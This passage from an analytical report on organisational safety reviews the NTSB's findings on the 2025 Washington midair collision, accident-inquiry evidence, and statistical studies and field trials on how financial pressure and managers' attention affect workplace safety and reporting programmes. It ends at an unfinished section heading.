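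The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path down the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the eastern shore would have passed about 75 feet below an airplane on a normal approach. Controllers often relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airplanes.

The FAA regulates aviation, but it also runs air traffic control through its Air Traffic Organization. It was therefore the employer of the controllers who reported, as well as the body that could move the route. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives these counts of reports related to the airport:

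| Reports | Period | Total | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports (ASAP) | February 2020 to October 2024 | 16,116 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 520 | 26 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 172,518 | 90 |

About one in 20 of the controllers' voluntary reports concerned such a close call, compared with about one in 1,900 of their compulsory ones, so an analyst with little time would have found the hazard much faster in the voluntary reports. Homendy (2026) writes in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the FAA's quality reviewers did not normally search for voluntary reports.

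An automated system that used radar to find risky encounters flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers who assessed them classed none as a near midair collision. Their reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, which is a poor test of risk because the rules let two aircraft pass close together as long as one pilot says he can see the other.

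Controllers at the airport's tower had identified the danger before the 2025 collision. After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. Members recalled no formal answer, though one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The group later proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, one at the site of the 2025 collision. The FAA received the request in 2023 and refused it because its chart specification used "hotspot" only for places on the ground.

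Meanwhile, takeoffs, landings and other movements by air carriers at the airport rose from 175,224 in 1991 to 294,312 in 2024, and smaller aircraft largely disappeared. Many of the larger airplanes needed the longest runway, so controllers created space by sending some arrivals to runway 33, over Route 4. They also relied heavily on visual separation. These practices, which controllers called "making it work", kept traffic moving but exposed more airplanes to the conflict that their colleagues had been trying to remove. Managers resisted staff suggestions to lower the arrival rate.

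Until 2023, a tower supervisor who gave one controller both the airplane and the helicopter traffic had to record the time and the reason, but the tower then dropped this requirement. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both, although enough staff were present to split the work. The NTSB thought that having to write down a reason had made supervisors more likely to consider the risk.

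The NTSB's probable cause includes the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations. The FAA could not produce any record of the annual helicopter chart reviews that its own orders required. Mistakes by the helicopter crew and the tower also contributed, as did errors in the helicopter's altitude readings.

Tower controllers told investigators they felt comfortable using their voluntary programme, so it seems to have protected reporters reasonably well. Elsewhere in the Air Traffic Organization, some staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired. The main weakness at the tower was that the people who understood the hazard could only recommend changes, as was the case for the railroad review teams, and managers above them did not have to explain a refusal.

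The army had less safety information to act on. Pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. The army had also ordered a flight data monitoring programme but had not funded it.

This case is a weaker example of declining support than the other three. The proposal to move the route failed in 2013 and again in later years, so there is no clear earlier period in which the FAA acted on such advice. The case better shows that a reporting programme can run for years without being able to change anything expensive or politically awkward.

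### What the FAA has done since

The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, six weeks after the collision, and later eliminated the route. It also added cautionary areas to the helicopter chart where traffic is dense. These closely resemble the hotspots it had refused to add two years earlier, so the FAA could evidently overcome any obstacle in its chart specification.

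In December 2025 the FAA announced a single safety management system for the whole agency. It also audited helicopter charts nationwide, set a 29 October 2026 deadline for updating them, and planned to tighten its rules for designing helicopter routes in December 2026. A single system could combine data that offices had kept separate. But the Air Traffic Organization already had a safety management system with well-documented policies that its managers did not follow. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* therefore recommends an independent panel to review the organisation's safety culture and an outside audit of how it uses the system.

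Other parts of the response were less encouraging. The FAA's national analysis of helicopter routes, published in April 2025, left out Washington, and the FAA had not given the NTSB its separate analysis of the Washington area by the time of the final report. The FAA also reassigned the tower's managers, which the NTSB thought inconsistent with the culture the FAA claimed to want. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026) reports that a bill on collision-avoidance equipment passed the Senate but failed in the House of Representatives on 24 February 2026.

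### How knowing the outcome affects an inquiry

The Columbia board complained that investigations too often blame only the last step in a complex process. All four inquiries looked further back, but there is no obvious point at which to stop tracing causes. BP's own investigators did not identify earlier budget decisions as a critical factor or immediate cause of the Texas City explosion, while the Chemical Safety Board treated them as central. BP had an interest in the narrower answer, but the two inquiries could disagree while disputing few facts, because a budget cut made years earlier is never an immediate cause.

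Investigators also know, after an accident, which warning mattered. In the speech *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) called the Nimrod fire "an accident waiting to happen". He could presumably have said the same of other Nimrods that landed safely for years.

Before the collision, the Washington airport did not stand out in data from the system that orders airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The system issued 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights near Washington, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport had the 114th highest rate out of 257. However, the system suppresses these orders below 900 feet when an airplane is descending, and the collision happened at about 278 feet, so the measure could not detect this conflict where it was most dangerous.

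The hotspot proposal is the best evidence that the risk could be recognised without hindsight. Before the collision, controllers had identified three hotspots, and the collision happened at one of them.

Records made before an accident are stronger evidence than what people remember afterwards, and the four inquiries had both.

| Accident | On record before the accident | Disputed or reconstructed afterwards |
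|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Earlier foam strikes; the Node 2 date; the postponed analysis | How much pressure the schedule put on people |
| Texas City | The 25 percent target; the fall in injuries | Whether spending cuts caused the explosion |
| Nimrod XV230 | The savings target; the unfinished safety case; the burst duct | When airworthiness began to decline |
| Washington | Close call reports; the 2023 request for hotspots | The 2013 proposal to move Route 4, of which the NTSB could obtain no documents |

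### The organisations that had no accident

Even inquiries with good records have a selection problem, because they begin with disasters and rarely examine organisations that made the same cuts and had no accident. If most organisations in an industry cut their safety budgets at some point, investigators will find cuts before most disasters, whether or not the cuts did any harm.

Four randomly chosen inquiries that all found maintenance cuts would be only modest evidence that cuts are dangerous. Suppose 600 of 1,000 plants cut maintenance, and every plant has a 1 percent chance of a disaster over the next few years whether or not it made cuts. About six of the ten expected disasters would be at plants that made cuts, and four randomly chosen inquiries would all find cuts about 13 percent of the time. If cuts instead doubled the risk to 2 percent, about 12 of 16 disasters would be at those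 plants, and all four inquiries would find cuts about 32 percent of the time. The four inquiries here are weaker evidence still, because they are well known partly for what they found about management.

Inquiries are good at showing how a decision could have led to harm. They found that safety staff depended on shuttle managers for funding, that BP took reassurance from an injury rate that also led inspectors to go elsewhere, and that a chart office refused a warning because of a definition. A statistical study would probably miss these details, but an inquiry cannot show how often the same arrangements end in disaster.

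BP's five US refineries come closest to allowing a comparison between sites with weak safety programmes that had a major disaster and those that didn't. The Baker panel found process safety weaknesses at all five, but the other four had not had a disaster on the scale of the Texas City explosion. Managers at those four could have pointed to their records as proof that cost cuts had done no harm.

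## Statistical studies of accidents, profits and attention to safety

Inquiries rarely look at organisations that weakened their safety work and had no accident, but statistical studies can include them. Some researchers have followed drug companies, mines and airlines after accidents to see whether safety improved and for how long. Others have compared injury rates at companies under different degrees of financial pressure. These researchers tested two broad ideas from the models, that attention to safety fades after an accident and that safety worsens when money or time is short. They did not examine whether reporting programmes survived.

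### Drug companies after a serious error

NASA lost a second shuttle 17 years after the first, although it had reformed its safety work in between. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) uses this history to develop a theory of why organisations learn and then change back. In this theory, a serious error shifts attention from innovation and efficiency towards safety, but the effect weakens over time, and the return of other priorities leads to the next error.

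The researchers tested the theory on the companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error in those years. Such an error could lead to a drug's withdrawal, a regulator's refusal to approve it, or a new boxed warning on its label. They measured attention to innovation by patent applications, and attention to safety by drug tests and articles about new clinical trials. After a serious error, patent applications fell significantly and both safety indicators rose, but these changes then faded.

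The changes in these measures have other possible explanations. Companies usually apply for patents early in a drug's development and run large trials late, so a company that moved its best drugs out of the laboratory would show the same shift from patents to trials. A company may also run more trials for a commercial reason, to win approval for a drug that the regulator has refused. Trials end once they have produced their results, so a later fall in testing doesn't necessarily mean that managers have forgotten anything.

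The researchers also concluded that the return to other priorities led to further errors. Errors may also have increased because a company that develops more new drugs has more chances to make a serious error with one. According to *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review, Polidoro's explanation is that the press and public move on, while a quiet period gives managers a false sense of security.

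### Coal mines after a death

Deaths are a more reliable measure than patents and articles. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, examined fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006 to see whether a mine that had one became less likely to have another. BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster* reports a sample of 938 fatal accidents at 20,864 mines.

| Earlier event | Effect on the chance of a fatal accident | How long it lasted |
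|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85 percent lower | Two years, then fading to nothing by about five |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7 percent lower | One year |
| Fatal accident at another US mine | 2.5 to 3 percent lower | Stronger after three or four years, then fading |

Madsen expected mine operators to learn from deaths, but their mines were as dangerous as before within four or five years. The deaths probably had a delayed effect on other mines because they led to stricter regulation, which takes time to introduce.

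The 85 percent figure is probably less precise than it looks. An average mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years. If all mines were equally dangerous, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents would normally be followed by another at the same mine within two years, and an 85 percent reduction would leave about one. Mines that have had a death are probably larger or more dangerous than average, so the real numbers were likely higher, though still small.

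A mine may also become safer after a death because it produces less for a while or receives more inspections. In that case, the risk would return when production recovered or the inspectors left, even if managers had learned nothing.

Madsen's data could not show why the effect faded, but he pointed out that 37 percent of workers in the industry leave their jobs each year. If every worker were equally likely to leave, about 40 percent of those present at the accident would remain after two years and 10 percent after five, which is close to the pattern in the accident figures. In practice, more of the original workers would remain, because some jobs change hands repeatedly while workers in other jobs stay for decades. If turnover is the main cause, managers could stay interested in safety and still lose the benefit of an accident's lessons because nobody taught them to new staff.

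### Which close calls airlines learned from

US airlines now have so few accidents that they need other ways to learn. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied whether airlines became safer after near misses, their own accidents and other airlines' accidents. They found improvement after both kinds of accident. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), near misses prompted changes only where there were obvious signs of a major risk.

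Whether a risk was obvious depended largely on whether it had already caused an accident. *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (Claims Journal, 2016) gives fire on board and ice on the wings as examples of near misses that airlines took seriously. Airlines paid less attention to aircraft rolling on the runway when they should have been stationary, a problem that had not yet led to an accident.

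Airlines have to choose which events to focus on, because the international definition quoted in Georgetown University's account of the study covers any occurrence, other than an accident, that affected or could have affected the safety of a flight. Many such events are harmless, and a type that has never caused an accident in millions of flights may be less dangerous. Improvements are also easier to detect for familiar hazards, because there are past accidents to compare with. The airlines' choices may therefore have been more reasonable than the results suggest.

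Still, the result is a problem for close call programmes, because if managers act mainly on dangers they already recognise, reports of unfamiliar dangers are the least likely to change anything. Madsen suggested re-examining events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that now happen often. The foam strikes on NASA's shuttles would have fitted that description.

The apparent cause of a failure may also affect what an organisation learns. *Driven to Distraction* (2022) describes the wider evidence on learning from failure as inconclusive and even conflicting. It mainly argues that failures blamed on human error use up much of an organisation's limited attention. Many close call reports describe somebody's mistake, so a review team that concentrates on the mistake may have little attention left for the equipment or rules behind it.

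### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Stock market analysts publish forecasts of companies' profits, and investors can punish a company severely for falling short. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22 percent after it missed the forecast for one quarter of 2004 by a penny a share. A manager who expects to miss a forecast narrowly can sometimes meet it by spending less or getting more work out of the staff.

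In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) tested whether this harms workers. They compared companies that met or just beat their forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, because a company that only just reaches its target is more likely to have taken unusual steps to get there. Their sample combined financial results with injury records for individual workplaces and contained 35,350 yearly records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011.

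Injury rates were roughly 12 percent higher at the companies that met or just beat forecasts. *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) gives a range of 5 to 15 percent. About one worker in 24 was injured at these companies, compared with one in 27 elsewhere, a difference of about five injuries a year for every 1,000 workers. Injuries were higher where these companies had increased workloads or made unusual cuts to discretionary spending (costs that managers can reduce at short notice). The capability trap would predict this, since both changes can take time and money away from safety.

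The link was weaker where injuries were harder for managers to ignore. Among companies that met or just beat forecasts, injury rates were about 6.4 percent lower in highly unionised industries than in less unionised ones, and nearly 5 percent lower in states where employers paid more for injury insurance. The link was also weaker among companies with many government contracts, which can depend on a good safety record. Industries and states differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't show that unions or insurance premiums prevented injuries.

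The main weakness is that companies do not end up just above a forecast at random. A rush of orders could make workers busier, raise injuries and lift profits just past the target without any manager deciding to neglect safety. The comparison group also includes companies that tried to reach their forecasts and failed. If they too cut back on safety, the effect of financial pressure is larger than the 12 percent difference between the groups.

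Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates. They were also more likely to include safety clauses in chief executives' pay contracts and invested more in safety. The link was stronger where unions were weaker, perhaps because outside scrutiny matters more when workers have less power.

This result is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's. Analysts may encourage better safety over several years and still publish a forecast that managers are tempted to meet by cutting corners on safety in a difficult quarter. A company that wants to protect its safety programme might therefore benefit from more outside scrutiny, as long as the scrutiny covers safety as well as profits.

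### Debt and shortages of cash

A company can also neglect safety because it has trouble paying for it. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examines this using 43,721 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. The ideal test would randomly give extra money to one of two identical companies and compare their later injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw could not do this, so they used several imperfect substitutes.

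One study looked first at debt, because interest payments use up cash and existing debts make it harder to borrow more. When a company's debt rose by about 22 percent of its assets, a typical difference between companies, its injury rate the next year was 5.6 percent higher, and its rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day was 6.5 percent higher. These estimates compare each workplace with itself in other years, so they cannot be explained by indebted companies simply owning factories that are always more dangerous.

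Higher debt predicted more injuries for at least two years afterwards, but future debt was unrelated to current injuries. This makes it less likely that costly injuries were driving companies into debt. But companies' cash reserves and cash flow no longer predicted injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. The two researchers warned against treating the debt result as strong evidence of a causal link.

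They then looked for events that had changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. The third column below shows their estimates divided by the average injury rate. The fourth shows their own figures for a larger change in cash flow (one standard deviation in their sample).

| Event | Companies affected | Difference in injury rate | Estimate for a larger change | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
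| Tax cut on foreign profits brought home after 2004 | Those with foreign profits | About 2 percent lower | 8.7 percent lower | Companies with foreign profits may differ in ways the data do not show |
| Credit shortage of 2007 and 2008 | Those with much debt due within a year | About 3 percent higher | 11.9 percent higher | The two groups differed, and their injury trends had diverged before the crisis |
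| Changes in oil prices | Oil producers that also owned other businesses | About 3 percent lower when oil prices rose 2.7 times | 8.4 percent lower | Only 150 workplaces, owned by 19 companies |

The larger estimates depend on assumptions about how much cash each event gave or took away, so the differences of 2 or 3 percent are more reliable. When the researchers compared workplaces only within the same industry, the tax result was also no longer statistically significant in one of their two types of analysis. But all three tests had results in the same direction and involved mostly different companies, so a single hidden difference between companies is unlikely to explain them all.

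Cohn and Wardlaw cite contrary evidence on debt from a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe, which found that more indebted companies committed fewer safety violations. The study had a small sample and did not compare each company with itself over time. It also counted violations, and a company can cut training or postpone maintenance in ways that injure people without breaking a rule an inspector would check.

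Lenders may add to the pressure when a company breaks the conditions of a loan. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports worse workplace safety after such breaches and attributes it to cost-cutting that creditors demand. A company that breaks its loan conditions is usually in trouble already, so the lenders' effect is hard to separate from that of its other problems. Either explanation would mean that support for a reporting programme is at risk when the company's finances deteriorate.

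### Profitable times can also be dangerous

In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that higher world metal prices substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules in US metal mines. They used changes in world prices because these give mines a reason to produce more that is unrelated to their own safety. The finding suggests that lack of money is not the whole problem, since safety got worse when business improved.

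A mine that stops for an hour of training or repairs loses an hour's production, which is worth more when prices are high. By contrast, Charles and colleagues found that events that gave mines more cash without raising the value of their output lowered injury rates. The same distinction may explain Cohn and Wardlaw's oil result. The workplaces in that test were outside the oil business, so their products were not necessarily worth more even though their parent companies had more money.

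These results suggest that a safety programme can lose funding in bad years and staff time in good ones. Managers who promise to restore a review team's hours when profits recover may find that the same people are then even more valuable in production. An agreed minimum number of hours would protect the team's time better than a budget that rises with profits.

### What injury rates and budgets leave out

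Effects of this size are almost impossible to detect at one workplace. The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample had 353 employees, and about 4.13 in every 100 were injured each year, which would mean about 15 injuries. A 5.6 percent increase would add less than one injury, while chance commonly moves the yearly count by three or four. Detecting such an effect requires data from thousands of workplaces. The accident inquiries could describe how managers made particular decisions but could not have measured a difference this small.

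Even in large samples, injury rates are an imperfect measure of how well managers attend to safety, because they also depend on hazards, workloads and luck. Falling injury rates at Texas City had reassured BP before the explosion. Injury rates also depend on whether workers and employers record injuries honestly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Occupational Injury and Illness Recordkeeping and Reporting* (2025) concluded that figures from a contractor at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee were not a reliable measure of the number or severity of injuries. Some workers hesitated to report injuries because they feared retaliation.

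This kind of error could hide the effect researchers are looking for. If financial pressure causes more injuries but also makes workers afraid to report them, the official rate may barely change. A manager who protects workers who report may see the rate rise, as happened with recorded run-through switches at one of the railroad pilots.

Safety spending is also hard to interpret. Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies generally do not track what they spend on safety, and that the costs include employees' time as well as equipment. Researchers therefore use broader figures, such as discretionary spending, which includes much besides safety. Even an exact safety budget could mislead. The aluminium company Alcoa spent $4 million on safety improvements at one plant in 1988, following three fatal accidents there since 1971. That amount may partly reflect work that managers had left undone in earlier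 years. A budget can also fall because the workplace has become safer and needs fewer repairs.

Injury and spending figures do not show whether managers gave a review team authority, answered its proposals or kept their promises to people who filed reports. A company could buy better equipment while punishing the workers who reported that the old equipment was dangerous. The statistical studies are therefore more useful for judging whether pressure harms safety in general than whether managers have stopped supporting a particular programme.

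### How long attention lasts

Madsen's coal-mine study gives the clearest timescale, with strong protection for about two years after a fatal accident and none after about five. But he measured accidents, so his figures show how long mines stayed safer and only indirectly how long managers stayed attentive. The drug company study used trials and patents, which are closer measures of attention, and also found a decline, but this may partly reflect how long trials and patents normally take.

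Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* cites Madsen and Desai (2010), who found that organisations lost knowledge gained from success faster than knowledge gained from failure. The paper also simulates the cycle of learning and forgetting. In its model, organisations that emphasise safety have fewer errors and so gather less knowledge from failure. The simulation adds no new data, but it produces the same problem as Cooke's model, in which success removes the losses that keep managers interested.

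Neither the coal-mine study nor the drug company study directly tracked how much time managers spent on safety. Researchers could track this at many companies by recording how often senior managers discussed safety, how long they took to answer proposals and how many hours they gave review teams. The records would have to start before an accident and continue for at least five years to show whether attention fades before the accident risk returns.

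If the coal-mine timescale applies elsewhere, a fatal accident's effect on a company's managers begins to weaken after about two years. Managers who start a programme after a death would do better to settle its staffing and budget within that time than to wait for the first renewal of a five-year agreement, when the accident may no longer influence them.

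## Field trials of ways to keep managers involved

The statistical studies suggest that attention to safety fades, but they can't show whether anything would sustain it. Field trials can better answer that question, because researchers change what managers do and compare the results with other workplaces or earlier months. The trials described here mostly targeted managers' attention, which costs less than staff or repairs. None varied a review team's budget or tested a confidential reporting programme like those of the railroads and airlines.

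### What workers hear from their supervisors

Workers can infer from their supervisors' daily questions that output matters more than safety, even though supervisors rarely say so. Dov Zohar, a management researcher at the Technion in Israel, reports in *Supervisory Messages as Leverage for Safety Climate Improvement* (2014) that only 19 percent of daily discussions in 413 work groups with high-risk jobs were about safety. By then he had spent more than a decade trying to raise that share by telling supervisors what it was in their own groups.

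Zohar's first trial, reported in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (2002), took place at a metal-processing plant. Researchers repeatedly asked workers about their latest exchange with their supervisor. Each week, the supervisor and the section manager received a figure for the share of exchanges in which safety had come up. That share rose from 9 percent to an average of 58 percent. Minor injuries fell in the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback and did not change in 18 comparison groups.

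Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, tested the method at an oil refinery, a bakery plant and a dairy plant, with 556 workers and 49 supervisors in total. They expected supervisors to return to their old habits when work was busy unless the managers above them also cared about safety. So every two weeks for three months, section managers told each supervisor how he ranked against his colleagues, expressed approval or disapproval, and agreed a goal for the next two weeks. Senior managers received summaries that set workers' behaviour beside productivity figures, to show them that the extra attention to safety was not reducing output. Observers counted unsafe acts throughout and for four months after the feedback stopped.

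| Workplace | Exchanges that touched on safety, before | Four months after feedback ended | Unsafe behaviour by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery, refining section | 35 percent | 70 percent | Near zero |
| Refinery, canning section | 25 percent | 65 percent | Near zero |
| Bakery plant | 54 percent | 68 percent | Near zero |
| Dairy plant | 15 percent | Nearly 50 percent | Nearly 30 percent |

The gains held or grew after the fortnightly feedback to supervisors ended, although people usually worry that gains from such programmes will fade. Zohar and Luria think this happened because senior managers had made safety part of the supervisor's job. That may be right, but the researchers kept visiting during those four months and asking workers what their supervisors had said, so the continued measurement may also have helped.

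None of the three plants had a comparison group, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed. The correlations between supervisors' talk and workers' unsafe acts, which ranged from −0.57 to −0.91, do not show that one caused the other, because any two measures that move steadily in opposite directions over 40 weeks will correlate strongly.

The dairy results are the most informative. Workers jammed doors open because closing them meant stopping a cart or forklift twice at every doorway. This habit improved least, and workers still jammed doors open about 40 percent of the time at the end. A supervisor's encouragement may be enough to get people to wear earplugs, but it has less effect when the safe method slows the job down. At management's request, the trial at this plant also gave supervisors feedback on quality. Supervisors talked about quality more than safety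 at the start. By the end they talked more about both, but the gap was just as wide.

### A randomised test

*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) provides the best evidence for supervisor feedback. Zohar and Polachek ran their trial at a heavy manufacturing company with 364 production workers in 26 teams, and used random numbers to choose 13 supervisors to receive feedback. One of the 13 was about to retire and refused, so he swapped places with a randomly chosen supervisor from the other group.

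Students rang workers' mobile phones at random times of day and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor in their last conversation. They reached seven to nine workers in each team. Each supervisor in the feedback group then had a private session of 30 to 45 minutes with a graduate student, who explained the ratings and asked for a goal on each topic. The calls and feedback sessions were repeated six weeks later. The graduate students had about an hour's training, so a company could copy the method cheaply.

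| Measure | Feedback group, before and after | Control group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived importance of safety to the supervisor (1 to 3) | 1.84, then 2.78 | 1.68, then 1.89 |
| Perceived importance of speed (1 to 3) | 2.27, then 1.41 | 2.38, then 2.32 |
| Workers' view of the priority given to safety (1 to 5) | 3.32, then 3.93 | 3.19, then 3.29 |
| Workers' reports of their own safe behaviour (1 to 5) | 2.81, then 3.20 | 2.75, then 2.93 |
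| Safety audit score (1 to 10) | 6.01, then 7.79 | 6.23, then 6.09 |

The audit scores matter most because the two outside consultants who inspected each team's work area did not know which supervisors had received feedback. Workers, however, could have noticed that someone wanted them to talk about safety. The supervisors all worked at one site and could discuss the feedback with each other, which would tend to shrink the difference between the groups.

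The average ratings for teamwork messages include 0.77 and 0.84, which are impossible on a scale that starts at 1. Zohar and Polachek may have rescaled those answers, or the figures may contain an error. The audit results do not depend on these ratings.

The trial ended with questionnaires and audits six to eight weeks after the feedback phase. Zohar and Polachek had planned to return a year later but cancelled the visit when the company changed owners. They say casual conversations suggested the effect had lasted for at least some participants, but such conversations are very weak evidence.

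Supervisors are also the lowest level of management. They can mention safety more often without anyone's permission, but they usually can't hire an analyst or protect a worker from a disciplinary hearing. The trial shows that a company can cheaply change what supervisors communicate, and that doing so can change some of the hazards a team controls itself. The researchers had removed from the audit any hazard that only senior managers could fix.

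### Senior managers on the wards

Hospitals in the United States and Britain have tried to involve more senior managers. Under "management by walking around", senior managers visit the places where staff treat patients, ask what is wrong and help to fix it. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested an 18-month programme of this kind that began in January 2005. They randomly chose 92 US hospitals, then randomly selected 24 of these to run the programme.

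In each round, four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the head of nursing, each spent half an hour to two hours watching the work in one part of the hospital. They held an open meeting there about safety, then met the local manager and some staff to decide which problems to tackle and who would be responsible. A round took about three months, and the managers then moved to another area. The programme covered operating theatres, intensive care, emergency departments and ordinary wards.

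Before and after the trial, nurses at all the hospitals answered four questions about whether quality and safety were improving. On a five-point scale, the average answer in the treatment hospitals fell by 0.17 relative to the same kinds of work area in the control hospitals, roughly as if one nurse in six had marked every answer a point lower. The effect is small, but Tucker and Singer had expected nurses' answers to improve.

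Most hospitals carried out the visits. Staff in the average work area raised 19 problems, and managers acted on 11 of them. Tucker and Singer suspect that the programme raised hopes and then disappointed them. In one emergency department, the manager spent the whole meeting asking staff to rank their problems instead of discussing solutions, and the department solved none of the problems. The safety officer at another hospital said that when staff became more aware of problems but saw no results, the subject became "a bone of contention".

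The nurses' answers don't show that patients were any less safe. Hospitals refused to share their incident records, so Tucker and Singer had to rely on nurses' opinions. A nurse who has just heard her colleagues list 19 hazards may well rate the ward lower even if it hasn't changed. Her opinion still matters to a reporting programme, because staff who expect no answer have little reason to report.

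### Which problems to solve first

The effect varied a great deal between work areas. Tucker and Singer found that nurses' views improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, meaning that staff could fix them within 30 days. Views also improved more where a senior manager took responsibility for a larger share of the problems. Solving the problems that staff had scored as most serious and frequent made no detectable difference.

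The published effects are too large. According to the article, a typical difference between work areas in the share of easy problems (27 percentage points) was associated with a rise of 1.0 in nurses' scores. But 1.0 is the estimate for an increase in that share from 0% to 100%, so a difference of 27 points would be associated with a rise of about 0.27. The same correction reduces the figure for senior managers' responsibility from 0.79 to about 0.18, which is still about as large as the average harm from the programme.

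Hospitals chose which problems to solve and who should be responsible for them, rather than being randomly assigned either practice, so a well-run hospital could have done both and pleased its nurses for other reasons. The finding about easy problems rests on 24 work areas in eight hospitals, the only ones that filled in the scores. Staff in those areas solved 88 percent of the most serious problems on average, which left little variation to compare, so the finding does not show that serious problems can wait.

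Tucker and Singer attribute both findings to action on problems, since easy problems get solved quickly and senior managers can find the money for solutions. Their data give this explanation only limited support. The overall share of problems that a work area resolved, which was their most direct measure of action, had no clear relationship with nurses' views. Perhaps nurses cared more about who took up a problem, or how soon, than about how many were resolved.

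Accounts of individual wards also call for some caution. Only about five nurses per work area answered each survey, so a ward's score could drop sharply just because different people replied. Of the 15 work areas that declined most, 11 had started at or above the median, as would be expected from regression to the mean.

Still, the trial is a reason not to judge a programme by how many reports it gathers. In Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm*, the researchers advise acting on known problems and building the capacity to solve more before generating large numbers of reports. The railroad teams that began with small fixes were in effect following this advice. But an 18-month trial covers only the period of early gains, so it can't show whether quick repairs keep managers interested once the remaining problems are expensive.

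### Three years in Michigan's intensive care units

A programme in Michigan has a longer record. Doctors give very sick patients drugs and fluids through catheters in large veins, and bacteria can enter the blood along these catheters. To prevent these infections, the programme asked staff to follow five practices, including washing their hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and removing catheters that a patient no longer needed. Each unit counted its infections every month and saw its own rate.

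To join, a hospital had to send a letter of commitment signed by a senior executive. It also had to form a team that included a senior executive, plus a doctor and a nurse who could each give 20 percent of their effort to the project. Few safety programmes ask for so much in writing at the start. Because every hospital had to meet these requirements, comparing the hospitals cannot show whether the requirements helped.

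*Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010) followed the units for three years. Adjusted for hospital size and type, the infection rate was 62 percent below its starting level at about 18 months and 66 percent below it at 36 months. The median unit had no infections in a typical quarter.

In Cooke's simulation, lessons fade in quiet periods. Most of these units went long periods with few infections or none, but the infection rate did not rise again. The monthly count may have kept people's attention on the problem, as Cooke hoped near-miss reports would. Staff also told the researchers that they valued the feedback and the involvement of senior leaders who reviewed the data, but Pronovost and colleagues had no money to test which factors mattered.

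Outside support continued throughout the study, but its form changed. A federal agency paid for the first phase. After that, units paid the state hospital association a fee to keep meeting and working with the researchers on other safety projects. A health insurer also paid hospitals, at first for submitting data and later according to the state's infection rate. The insurer's payments gave managers a financial reason to stay involved. They perhaps also gave staff a reason to count doubtful cases leniently, although everyone used the same official definitions.

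Thirteen of the 103 units refused to pay the fee, left, and supplied no more data. These units would have best shown what happens when support stops. Until they left, their infection rates had been similar to the others'. Even if all 13 had gone straight back to their old rates, the average for all 103 would still have been about 58 percent below the starting level, assuming units of equal size. The missing data therefore cannot account for the result.

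The study had no control group, and only 55 units supplied figures from before the programme. National improvements in infection control could account for part of the fall. PSNet's *Sustaining reductions in central line-associated bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (2017) describes a ten-year analysis by members of the same team. This gives the programme an unusually long record, but without a comparison group, the extra years do not show how much of the fall was due to the programme.

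Smaller programmes can't easily tell whether their gains have lasted. *An educational program for decreasing catheter-related bloodstream infections in intensive care units* records four infections in the year before training, none in the first full year afterwards, and one in each of the next three years. The article concludes that the improvement was not sustained, because the difference from the starting rate was no longer statistically significant. But the later rates were about a fifth of the original, and the counts are too small to show whether the gain lasted.

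### The consultancy's 73 clients

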